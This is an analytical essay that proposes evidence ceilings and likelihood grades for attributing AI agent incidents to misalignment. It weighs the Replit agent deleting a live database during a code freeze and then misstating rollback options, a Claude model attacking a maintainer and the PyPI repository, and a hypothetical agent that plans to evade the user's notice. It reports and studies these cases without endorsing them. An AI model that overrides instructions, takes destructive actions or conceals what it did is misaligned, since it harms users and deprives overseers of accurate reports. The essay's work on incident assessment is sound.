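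Naranjo and colleagues traced most of the remaining disagreement to the question about alternative causes. That is discouraging for incident editors, whose main task is to weigh misalignment against other explanations. Mouton and colleagues' assessors agreed more on which cases were "unassessable" (0.77, on a measure where 1 is full agreement) than on which were "possible" (0.60) or "probable" (0.55). The numbers are small, but editors may likewise find it easier to agree on whether the evidence is good enough to grade than on the grade itself.

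None of this shows that the grades are correct. No independent test reveals which reactions a drug caused, and Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge that assessors could agree and all be wrong. The WHO-UMC guidance also warns that causality assessment can't prove a connection or accurately measure its likelihood.

### A table of ceilings for misalignment

The table below applies the same approach to misalignment. It combines the drug-safety categories, the IPCC's rule that weak evidence gets no probability, and the limits that some incident collections already set. No database or standards body has adopted it. The likelihood terms come from the US intelligence directive.

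| Evidence tier | Highest confidence level | Likelihood grades permitted | What would lift the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press account alone | None; describe the evidence | None | A complete session log, or records from a direct witness |
| User log | Low | None | A matching record that the user could not edit, and a test on the same model version |
| Developer disclosure without data | Low | None | Transcripts, and tests that could have contradicted the developer's explanation |
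| Developer disclosure with tests | Moderate | "Unlikely" to "likely" (20–80%) | Outsiders who choose and run their own tests |
| Outside investigation with access to the records and the model | High | "Very unlikely" to "very likely" (5–95%) | Known error rates for the investigators' methods |

Evidence too weak to establish misalignment is usually too weak to rule it out. "Malfunction" is also a claim about what happened inside the system, so the same limits apply to it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes rental management software. The OECD monitor's AI-generated summary attributes this to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". If that explanation rests on press coverage, it should get no grade either.

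The table covers only claims about what the system understood or was trying to do. Editors can often grade the other parts of an attribution with much more confidence. For instance, if a log shows that the instruction to delete came from a planted document, editors can attribute the incident to misuse on that evidence.

A press account alone barely helps to distinguish an agent that misread a code freeze from one that disregarded it, because a reporter would write much the same story about both. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues allow a secondary report no more than medium confidence, and that rating covers only the easier question of whether the event took place. Screenshots that a user has selected belong in this tier too.

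*User log.* A complete log is much more informative, because an editor can use it to check who asked for what and whether the prohibition reached the agent. But a user can seldom supply one. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what a company would need to claim on its insurance after its own AI system caused a loss, distinguishes reconstructing the event from reconstructing the whole state of the system at the time, and a complete log would have to cover both, including the system's memory, credentials and any approvals. Even then, the log would usually be consistent with the agent having either misread the prohibition or disregarded it, so a likelihood based on it would mostly reflect the editor's prior belief.

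When a developer discloses an incident without data, readers can't check its explanation, and even a sincere explanation may be premature, as Anthropic's July interpretation of its security incidents was. Such a disclosure can therefore support no higher a grade than a user log can.

A developer's disclosure can reasonably support a likelihood grade if it includes tests in which someone changed the conditions and checked whether the behaviour changed as it should if the explanation were correct. Confidence should be no higher than "moderate" because the developer still chooses which tests to run, how to score them and which to publish. Anthropic's September account of the Mythos 5 attack could support "likely (55–80%)" with moderate confidence if recklessness counts as misalignment.

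*Outside investigation with access.* Investigators who can read the records and run the model can choose tests that the developer would not have chosen. If they can do only one of the two, their evidence should permit no higher grade than the row above allows. That limit would apply to METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, since the investigators could not run the main model involved.

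The table omits "almost certain" (95–99%), the top grade on the American scale, because it would imply that the investigators' methods are wrong less than one time in twenty, and nobody has measured how often they are wrong. The WHO-UMC system similarly excludes most events from "certain" because they are not distinctive enough to identify the drug. No known behaviour is as distinctive of misalignment as grey baby syndrome is of chloramphenicol.

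AI investigators can return a model to the same moment in a simulated environment a hundred times without harming anyone, whereas giving a patient a suspect drug again is rarely ethical. The table therefore sets a higher testing requirement than a drug-safety assessor could reasonably demand.

### The Replit deletion as the evidence arrived

The user in the Replit case was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. On 18 July 2025 he posted on X that Replit had gone "rogue during a code freeze" and deleted the entire database. LatestLY, a news site that reproduced the posts, reports that he also shared screenshots of the agent's replies.

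An editor working that day would have had one party's account and no basis for grading the cause. The right entry would have said only that a customer reported an agent deleting a live database against instructions, and that misalignment, malfunction, misuse and a faulty set-up all remained possible. The OECD monitor's summary of the incident adds a motive, stating that the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error". Coding agents also create placeholder records as a normal part of building an app, so the fake data does not establish that motive.

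#### What the posted replies add

In its most informative reply, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that it had run "npm run db:push" without permission because it "panicked". In many projects, a command with that name changes a database's structure to match the code, and it can destroy data as a side effect. If that happened here, the agent may have meant to update the database without expecting to delete data.

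The agent's stated reason is also more consistent with a mistake than the word "panicked" suggests. According to SaaStr's account, the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. An agent that believed the database was already empty would have expected the commands to destroy little. It would still have broken the freeze, but the harm would have come from a false belief about the data.

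That reading depends on how the agent described itself when questioned. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also scored the event 95 out of 100 on a "data catastrophe scale". A language model can write a fluent confession whether or not it has access to the reasons for its earlier actions, so the confession is about equally likely under either explanation.

The screenshots show answers given after the event, so they do not amount to a user log. An editor would need the messages and tool output from before the event, and the recovery may have put some of those at risk. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a description of the rollback as covering database changes and "AI conversation context". A user who restores data this way should export the session first, in case the rollback also removes the conversation.

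#### What the company's statement adds

On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and promised separate databases. His statement establishes that the deletion happened and is evidence that a faulty set-up contributed to it.

Masad's statement also weakens one piece of apparent evidence for misalignment. The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, and much of the coverage called this a lie. But according to TechTarget, Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and SaaStr specifies that the missing documents covered backups and rollbacks. An agent without them could easily have given the wrong answer in good faith. According to Fortune, Lemkin himself thought the agent might have made the answer up or might not have known about the recovery options.

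The statement includes no explanation of why the agent ignored the freeze. In the post, as quoted by NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", but Replit does not appear to have published one. This is a developer disclosure without data, so the grade can be no higher than low confidence, with no likelihood assigned.

#### What the later account adds

In an article written after Replit announced its fixes, SaaStr reported that development and production had shared a single database and that enforcing a true code freeze was "simply impossible" on the platform. Leung and colleagues, who use Replit as one of their examples, would not count such a freeze as a control boundary, because a written instruction does not stop a system that still has the tools and credentials to act.

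Lemkin had also given eleven separate warnings in capital letters, which makes it very hard to argue that the act was within the user's intentions. The warnings are weaker evidence of defiance, because SaaStr describes the agent as making unauthorised code changes throughout the freeze periods. An agent that repeatedly breaks an instruction while doing routine work may be poor at retaining instructions, which would be a malfunction. The log could help by showing whether the warnings were still in the agent's context when it ran the command.

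With all of this in hand, the editor could write:

- *Deletion occurred:* high confidence, because the customer and the company both confirm it.
- *Deletion contravened instructions:* moderate confidence, from the user's account of the warnings and the company's acknowledgement of the freeze.
- *Faulty set-up contributed:* moderate confidence, from the shared database.
- *Misalignment:* low confidence, no likelihood grade. Malfunction would explain the same behaviour. The session log and the promised postmortem would help to decide.

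Five days of new evidence thus improved three of the four lines but barely changed the last. Under the WHO-UMC categories, the misalignment claim would have been "unclassified" in July 2025, while the postmortem was pending. "Unassessable" may now be more accurate, unless Replit kept the session and can still run the same model.

### The same reasoning as odds

The ceilings approximate a calculation that an editor could do openly. All the figures in the illustration below are invented, and nobody has run the test it describes on the Replit agent.

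An editor starts with a 20% probability of misalignment, or odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A session log then arrives, in which the agent repeats the freeze instruction back to the user a few steps before the deletion. The editor thinks 80% of misaligned agents would have done this, compared with 40% of agents that went wrong for other reasons, so the evidence is twice as probable under misalignment:

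0.25 × (0.8 / 0.4) = 0.5, or a 33% probability

Next, investigators re-run the agent from the moment before the deletion and tell it plainly that the database is live and full of customer records. It deletes the data anyway. The editor puts the chance of that at 60% for a misaligned agent and 10% otherwise, a ratio of six:

0.5 × (0.6 / 0.1) = 3, or a 75% probability

If the agent had stopped instead, the ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 and the probability would have fallen to 18%. One feasible experiment could therefore have more than doubled or nearly halved the initial 33%, which is a good reason not to publish that figure as a grade. The 75% after the test falls within "likely", the highest grade that the table permits for a developer's own tests.

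The calculation also shows a limit of the table, which is that the starting probability still matters after the evidence passes the ceiling. The two pieces of evidence together are 12 times as probable under misalignment. An editor who began at 50% would reach 92%, or "very likely" in the directive's terms, while one who began at 5% would reach only 39%, or "unlikely". A record with a likelihood grade should therefore also state the starting probability and the combined ratio, so that readers can substitute their own starting probability.

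Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the second is conditional on the first piece of evidence. An agent that has just repeated the freeze instruction may be more likely to respond to a reminder, whatever caused the deletion. An editor who overlooked this when estimating the 60% and the 10% could count some information twice.

Experience in drug safety gives little reason to drop ceilings and have editors publish odds for everything. A chapter on the NCBI Bookshelf, an online library run by the US National Library of Medicine, describes Bayesian assessment, which updates odds in this way, as "yet to be fully developed" for drug reactions. Drug assessors can at least draw on known rates of reactions in patients who took a drug and patients who did not. For misaligned and confused agents, the 60% and the 10% are guesses, and two editors could easily differ by a factor of three.

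### Objections to ceilings

Odds would preserve distinctions that ceilings remove. An editor may judge misalignment 10% likely in one incident and 45% likely in another, but if both are known only from user logs, both grades are left blank. This is a real loss for anyone who wants to rank incidents for follow-up, though editors can still rank them by their own working estimates because the ceiling applies only to the published grade. Readers mainly lose the editor's starting assumption.

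A more serious worry is that developers hold the best evidence and can prevent a grade by withholding it. The table reduces this advantage by applying the same limits to explanations that would clear the model. If a company blames a malfunction without publishing data, that explanation also gets low confidence and no likelihood.

Selective testing is harder to deal with. A developer might try three versions of the test above and publish only one in which the agent stops. If the results are independent, a misaligned agent would stop at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.6³ = 78%, and any other agent almost always would. The published result then lowers the probability of misalignment from 33% to 28%, whereas a single test published regardless of its result would have lowered it to 18%. Developers can remove this doubt by registering their tests in advance and reporting all of them. Until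 they do, editors should ask how many versions the developer ran.

Graded records will still tend to make open developers look worse than secretive ones. But a record can at least show why a grade is missing by borrowing the distinction between "unclassified" and "unassessable". An entry such as "Unclassified: the developer has the session log and declined to release it" shows readers that the developer withheld evidence, which an empty field would not.

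Early warnings also matter, because by the time outsiders have investigated one incident, the same model may have caused many others. Drug regulators face this problem constantly. The WHO-UMC system gives previous knowledge a smaller role because its purpose is to detect unknown reactions. Naranjo's questionnaire suits that purpose less well, because it gives the first point only to reactions that have been reported before.

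Incident databases can handle warnings separately from causes. An alert can go out as soon as an agent deletes a customer's database, with the cause field left blank. Most protective measures do not depend on the cause. Replit began separating its databases within days, before its postmortem, and the separation would help whether the agent was confused or misaligned. Where the cause does matter, as in a decision to withdraw a model, the possible harm may justify acting on a 20% or 30% probability of misalignment. The decision-maker can do that without the database listing misalignment as the established cause.

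A cluster of ungraded incidents can also justify an investigation, but it should not raise the grade of any single incident. Ten database deletions by the same agent show that something is wrong with it. But if a malfunctioning agent would be as likely as a misaligned one to produce that pattern, the pattern doesn't favor either explanation.

The kind of source is a poor guide to how well the evidence distinguishes between the explanations. A user's log might show the agent acknowledging the freeze, reasoning that the user will not notice, and going ahead. That log would be better evidence of the agent's disposition than a 200-page outside report that established only the sequence of commands. Two rows in the table already depend on whether the developer ran tests, but the others still rank evidence largely by who supplied it.

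A rule based on source type has a practical advantage, because different people will apply it in the same way and outsiders can check that they did. Two editors can easily agree on whether a document is a press story or a test report. They will probably agree less often on how well it distinguishes misalignment from malfunction, since the assessors had trouble with alternative causes. The rule will sometimes be wrong, and whether consistency is worth those errors depends on what an editor may do when the rule plainly gives the wrong answer.

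### Fixed ceilings and stated exceptions

With a fixed ceiling, the user log just described could never support a likelihood grade. The main advantage is that a ceiling helps editors resist pressure. Editors of a public database will hear from companies that want a grade lowered and from campaigners who want one raised, and they can easily answer both by saying that the rule does not permit it. Grades also stay comparable, because "likely" always means that somebody ran a test.

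In Mouton and colleagues' study, all four assessors complained that the Liverpool flowchart steered them towards "probable" when they thought a case was "definite". In three cases, including one of low blood sugar in a patient taking insulin, both assessors using the WHO-UMC categories chose "definite" and both using the flowchart chose "probable". Insulin is designed to lower blood sugar, so it is hard to see what further evidence a "definite" grade should have required.

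The WHO-UMC system combines the two approaches in its top category, "certain". This category normally requires re-exposure, but an assessor may waive that requirement if the evidence in the report is already convincing. The requirement for a distinctive event has no such exception.

An incident database could divide its rules the same way. The bar on "almost certain" should be fixed, because no single log can supply the missing error rates. An editor could exceed the other ceilings by one row, under conditions strict enough to keep exceptions rare:

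- The editor names the particular observation that justifies the exception and estimates how probable it would be under misalignment and under each rival explanation.
- Somebody has checked the observation against a record that its supplier could not have altered.
- A second editor, who has not seen the first one's grade, also concludes that the evidence deserves the higher row.
- The record marks the grade as an exception, so that anyone counting incidents can leave it out.

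The second and third rows have the same ceiling, so they should count as one row when applying an exception. A user log or an unsupported developer statement can then rise to the limits for a developer's tests, and a press account can rise only to low confidence.

The log in which the agent reasons that the user will not notice might qualify for an exception to the user-log ceiling, because an agent that had misread or forgotten the freeze would hardly ever write that. The main alternative explanations are that the user staged the exchange or edited the text. The editor could check for both using the full conversation and the developer's stored copy. If both editors agreed, the entry could read: "Likely misalignment (55–80%), moderate confidence. Exception to the user-log ceiling: the agent acknowledged the prohibition and planned to evade notice."

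The Replit replies would not qualify. The model could have written "I panicked" after a misreading, a software fault or deliberate disregard, so an editor who tried to fill in the first condition would find no explanation under which the sentence was improbable. Requiring editors to write down those estimates is probably the most useful part of the procedure, because an editor impressed by a vivid quotation has to work out whether it helps distinguish between the explanations.

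Exceptions could still become routine, much as "moderate" became the default confidence level in intelligence reports. A database can check for this by publishing how often its editors make exceptions and whether they raise or lower the grade. If editors make most exceptions for one kind of evidence, such as complete logs with readable reasoning, the ceiling for that row is probably too low and the database should change the rule. If the exceptions mostly raise the grade of incidents that attracted heavy press coverage, the editors are probably responding to the coverage.

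## Filling in, revising and counting graded records

Readers can check a grade only if the record contains the evidence and reasoning behind it. The table below shows a full record, filled in twice for Claude Mythos 5's attack through the PyPI software repository, using what Anthropic had published by each of two dates. The grades are illustrative and follow the proposed ceilings. Each of the first four rows gives likelihood, confidence, evidence tier and source, in that order.

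| Field | Version 1, 30 July 2026 | Version 3, 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Almost certain (95–99%); moderate; developer disclosure without data; July post | Almost certain (95–99%); high; developer disclosure with tests; published transcript |
| Autonomy | Very likely (80–95%); moderate; developer disclosure without data; July post | Almost certain (95–99%); high; developer disclosure with tests; published transcript |
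| Contravention | Very likely (80–95%); moderate; developer disclosure without data; July post | Very likely (80–95%); moderate; developer disclosure with tests; September assessment |
| Disposition (misalignment) | Unknown; low; developer disclosure without data; July post | Likely (55–80%); moderate; developer disclosure with tests; September assessment |
| Rival: honest mistake (malfunction) | Unknown; low | Unlikely (20–45%); moderate |
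| Rival: misuse | Not assessed | Very unlikely (5–20%); moderate |
| Faulty set-up contributed | Almost certain (95–99%); moderate | Almost certain (95–99%); high |
| Origin of the disposition in training | Not assessed | Unknown |
| Definition of misalignment | A disposition to act against the developer's evident intention; recklessness counts; no separate goal or knowledge of harm needed; an honest mistake does not count | Unchanged |
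| Reason for the disposition grade | The only evidence is what the model wrote that it believed | Stronger signs that the internet was real did not reduce the behaviour in re-runs |
| Evidence still to come | Transcript; outside review | METR's investigation |
| Coders | Editor A | Editors A and B, working separately |

Both versions use the same definition, so the disposition grade changed only because of new evidence. Anthropic's change of view, by contrast, was partly about whether to count recklessness as misalignment.

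The attack on a software maintainer during AISI's tests needs a separate record, although the same model carried it out. AISI had switched on internet access deliberately, so the "faulty set-up" field would have a different value. The later experiments on that attack could still justify a fourth version of the PyPI record, because they tested the same model's disposition. The editor should mark these experiments as indirect evidence.

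### "Unknown", "not assessed" and "unlikely"

"Not assessed" means nobody has examined the question. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its July search had missed. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by 9 September Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of it. A record of that incident should have "not assessed" in the disposition field.

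"Unknown" means somebody has investigated and the evidence does not support a grade. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause, so that field changes from "not assessed" to "unknown" between the two versions. "Unlikely" is a finding that the probability is 20–45%.

An editor who sees the value "not assessed" should ask somebody to look at the evidence. If the value is "unknown", the editor should seek a new kind of evidence or note that nobody can obtain it. If it is "unlikely", the editor may be justified in moving on to another case.

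Merging the three values also distorts totals. Suppose a database has 100 incidents, with misalignment graded "likely" in 10 and "unlikely" in 20, and the other 70 ungraded. Software that treats an empty field as "no" will report likely misalignment in 10% of incidents. Among the graded incidents, the share is 33%. Neither percentage shows how often misalignment is likely among the 70 ungraded incidents. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the main problems with raw incident counts, and their own method treats abstention as a valid finding.

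### Why old versions matter

Anthropic's explanation changed in stages. On 3 August, Anthropic corrected the name of a test in the July post's account of the OpenAI incident, which does not affect this record. On 31 August, it first named alignment problems as part of the cause, which warrants a second version of the record. The disposition field should still have stayed at "unknown", because the 31 August post did not include the tests that later supported the new explanation.

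If the editor overwrites the July entry, a reader who finds an article calling the attack an operational failure cannot tell whether the reporter made a mistake or accurately described what Anthropic believed at the time. Readers should also be able to see from old versions what changed a grade. Here it was a set of experiments, but in another case it might be a complaint from the developer.

Kumar and colleagues give every entry in the Agent Incident Registry a permanent number that they never reassign, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the Replit deletion. The number identifies the incident, but the grade can change, so a citation of the grade also needs a version number or date.

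New reports of an old incident can also justify a new version of its record. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research on US reports of aircraft striking wildlife. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources. An editor who merges duplicates should therefore keep any evidence that only the later report contains.

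### What agreement between coders measures

Two editors may read the same evidence and fill in different grades. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked for this in their study of posts on X by having two expert reviewers score 52 posts on its scale from 0 to 9. They used quadratic weighted kappa, a form of kappa for ordered scales that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the coders' scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

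The expected difference comes from pairing one coder's scores with the other's at random. The two reviewers had a kappa of 0.70. The researchers then averaged the reviewers' scores to make a consensus score, with a discussion wherever the two differed by more than two points. They compared nine language models with this consensus, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, at 0.77.

This doesn't show that the model judges posts better than a person. Averaging two people's scores usually reduces random error, so a third coder could agree with the average more than the two people agree with each other. The researchers also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts, which probably makes that model look slightly better than it is.

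Kappa can also be high when coders disagree about exactly the cases that matter. Suppose two coders score ten posts. They agree on two 0s, two 1s and two 8s, but one gives the other four posts a 4 and the other gives them a 5. The average squared difference is 0.4, against 16.56 expected by chance:

κ = 1 − 0.4 / 16.56 = 0.98

Agreement looks almost perfect, yet with a cut-off of 5 the first coder counts two incidents and the second counts six. A database should therefore report both kappa and how often its coders' grades fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

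The check on 52 posts could also easily miss rare errors. Opus 4.6 scored 183,420 posts and gave 895 of them a 5 or more. If it wrongly gave such a score to two posts in every thousand, about 367 of the 895 (41%) would be false reports. There is no evidence that this happened.

Agreement also doesn't show that a grade is right, because a convincing staged screenshot could fool both reviewers and the model. Opus 4.6's scores were highly consistent when it scored the posts again (0.98), but it could have repeated the same mistakes.

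### How the cut-off changes the count

The headline figure of 698 incidents on X depends on counting every incident that scores 5 or more. With a cut-off of 6 the total is 182, with 7 it is 30, and with 8 only the matplotlib incident remains. The 516 incidents that score 5 make up 74% of the 698. Under the rubric, a score of 5 means that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is relatively minor, or there is some doubt about the incident's credibility.

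Scores above 6 also depend on severity, so the 30 incidents scored 7 or more are not necessarily the 30 most certain cases of misalignment. A database with separate fields for likelihood and confidence could count the records rated "likely" or above at each confidence level, without mixing in severity.

The cut-off may also affect trends. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the posts that passed their initial screening increased 1.7-fold, so growth in posting alone probably doesn't explain the rise in incidents. Wider use of agents might explain it. The 30 incidents that scored 7 or more are too few to show reliably whether serious cases grew at the same pace.

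Uncertain labels can change a total just as much. In the Agent Incident Registry, the curators judged that the agent itself acted in 380 records, and 124 of those (33%) involved realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence. The curators marked the agent's role as debatable in 65 of the 380 records and in 48 others outside that group. Depending on which of these debatable records are counted, the share with realised harm ranges from 27% to 42%.

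Narrowing this range would require finding out who acted in the debatable cases. Collecting more records of the same kind would not necessarily help, because the range isn't a margin of error from sampling. An incident database could calculate a similar range for misalignment by counting every "unknown" as no for the lower end and as yes for the upper end.

Counts also depend on the choice of sources. Among the 336 registry records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved realised harm. Leaving out the largest single source, a security website with 75 records, none involving realised harm, raises the share to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Research demonstrations and responsible disclosures of security flaws seldom involve real harm, so the share depends heavily on how many of them the curators collected.

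### Counting records or adding probabilities

An editor can add up the probabilities of all the records instead of counting those above a cut-off. Suppose one database has ten incidents, each with a 60% probability of misalignment, and another has ten at 50%. A cut-off at "likely" (55% or more) gives counts of ten and zero. Adding the probabilities gives expected totals of six and five, which better reflects how similar the evidence is.

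If an editor starts every case with too high a probability of misalignment, the errors all push the sum up, and adding more records does not cancel them. Leaving out ungraded records also distorts the sum. If the first database also has 15 incidents marked "unknown", adding only the graded ones treats the unknown ones as having zero probability of misalignment. With them included, the total lies somewhere between 6 and 21.

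Neither method gives a rate of misalignment, because a rate also needs the number of occasions on which misalignment could have appeared. Mengesha and colleagues explain that raw counts depend on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI systems, and how often harm occurs per use. Even the number of harms can be unclear, since some records describe reports about many users. They searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 2 records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 records covered 2 cases and the 2025 records covered between 10,014 and 110,025.

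A denominator is useful only if it counts occasions when the incident could have happened. In its July search, Anthropic found its first three incidents in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Mythos 5 later took a severely harmful action in 82% of simulated runs. The two figures don't conflict, because many of the July runs may never have offered a comparable opportunity. Neither figure measures how often Claude acts recklessly in ordinary use.

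### Scoring grades against later findings

When a later investigation settles a cause, the database can check its earlier grade with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if misalignment was the cause and 0 if it was not. For an editor who gave misalignment 70%, the score is:

- if the investigation confirms misalignment: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
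- if it rules misalignment out: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better, and an editor who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Scoring a band such as "likely" requires a single number, either the editor's own estimate or the midpoint of the band. The database should score the version that was current before the new finding, which is another reason to keep earlier versions. It should also publish how many incidents each editor left ungraded, because an editor can get a good average score by grading only the easy ones.

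A meaningful check requires many settled cases. If an editor's 70% grades were right only 60% of the time, the gap would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, after about 84 settled cases at that grade.

AI incident databases are unlikely to have that many soon. Developers delete logs and retire models, and outside investigations are expensive. Wei and Heim add that public databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that AI incident investigation is still immature. Even a thorough inquiry may end with a probability or a dispute over definitions instead of an answer.

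The few settled cases will also be unusual, because they come from developers who kept the evidence and let somebody examine it. Good scores on them would be weak evidence that grades are reliable for incidents known only from screenshots.

An editor could instead score an early grade against the probability from a later, better investigation. If the editor gave 70% and the investigators gave 90%, the expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13. This allows many more comparisons, but it rewards agreement with the investigators even when they are wrong. Editors could also practise on transcripts from models whose motives experimenters have set. The database should score disposition separately from occurrence and autonomy, which are easier to settle, so that good results on those two don't hide poor results on disposition.

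### What a grade should trigger

The right threshold for acting depends on what the action costs. Suppose pausing an agent costs a company €50,000 and would prevent a loss of €500,000 if the agent is misaligned, but would prevent nothing otherwise. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability of misalignment exceeds 50,000 / 500,000 = 10%, so even a grade of "unlikely" (20–45%) would justify it. An editor should ask the developer to preserve the session log as soon as an incident appears credible, before grading the cause, because this request costs much less than a pause.

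Legal reporting duties also start before anyone knows the cause. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. If someone dies, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

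The link in question is between the system and the harm, so a provider would have to report a qualifying incident whether its system had misread an instruction or disregarded it. An editor should therefore not treat the existence of a legal report as evidence of misalignment, and a provider should not delay a report because the disposition field is marked "unknown".

Article 73 does not give a percentage for "reasonable likelihood", and editors should not assume that the phrase corresponds to "likely" on the American intelligence scale. The separate rule for deaths implies that "reasonable likelihood" requires more than suspicion, but does not specify how much more. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template to clarify the definitions and give examples.

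Two other provisions allow for evidence that arrives later. A provider may submit an incomplete first report and complete it later, much as an editor publishes successive versions of a record. The provider must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This notice gives the authorities a chance to ask for the original version of the system, which outside investigators would need for re-runs.

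As of late 2026, it is unclear which providers must already report under Article 73 of the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The amendment moved the main obligations for one large group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Provisions that the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 73 appears to be among them because it lies outside the postponed sections. The uncertainty arises because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

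General-purpose models with systemic risk, the category meant for the most capable models, have separate reporting rules, which the amendment did not delay (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The deadlines in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. For disruption and deaths, "reasonable suspicion" of a causal link is enough. Developers then send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

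These deadlines are much shorter than the time it takes to test a misalignment explanation. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and published its experiments 47 days later. The European rules may or may not have covered those tests, but an initial report within 15 days and an update four weeks later would both have come before Anthropic published the evidence for a "likely" grade. A regulator's form therefore needs an "unknown" option for the cause, or developers will have to guess.

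The general-purpose AI code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers causes in more detail. Its third draft, in 2025, called for a description of the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not explained how developers should conduct the analysis or what information they should use. Without such rules, a developer could meet this requirement with an explanation as untested as Anthropic's in July. Regulators could ask developers to list the rival explanations they considered, the tests they ran on each, and any result that counted against their preferred explanation.
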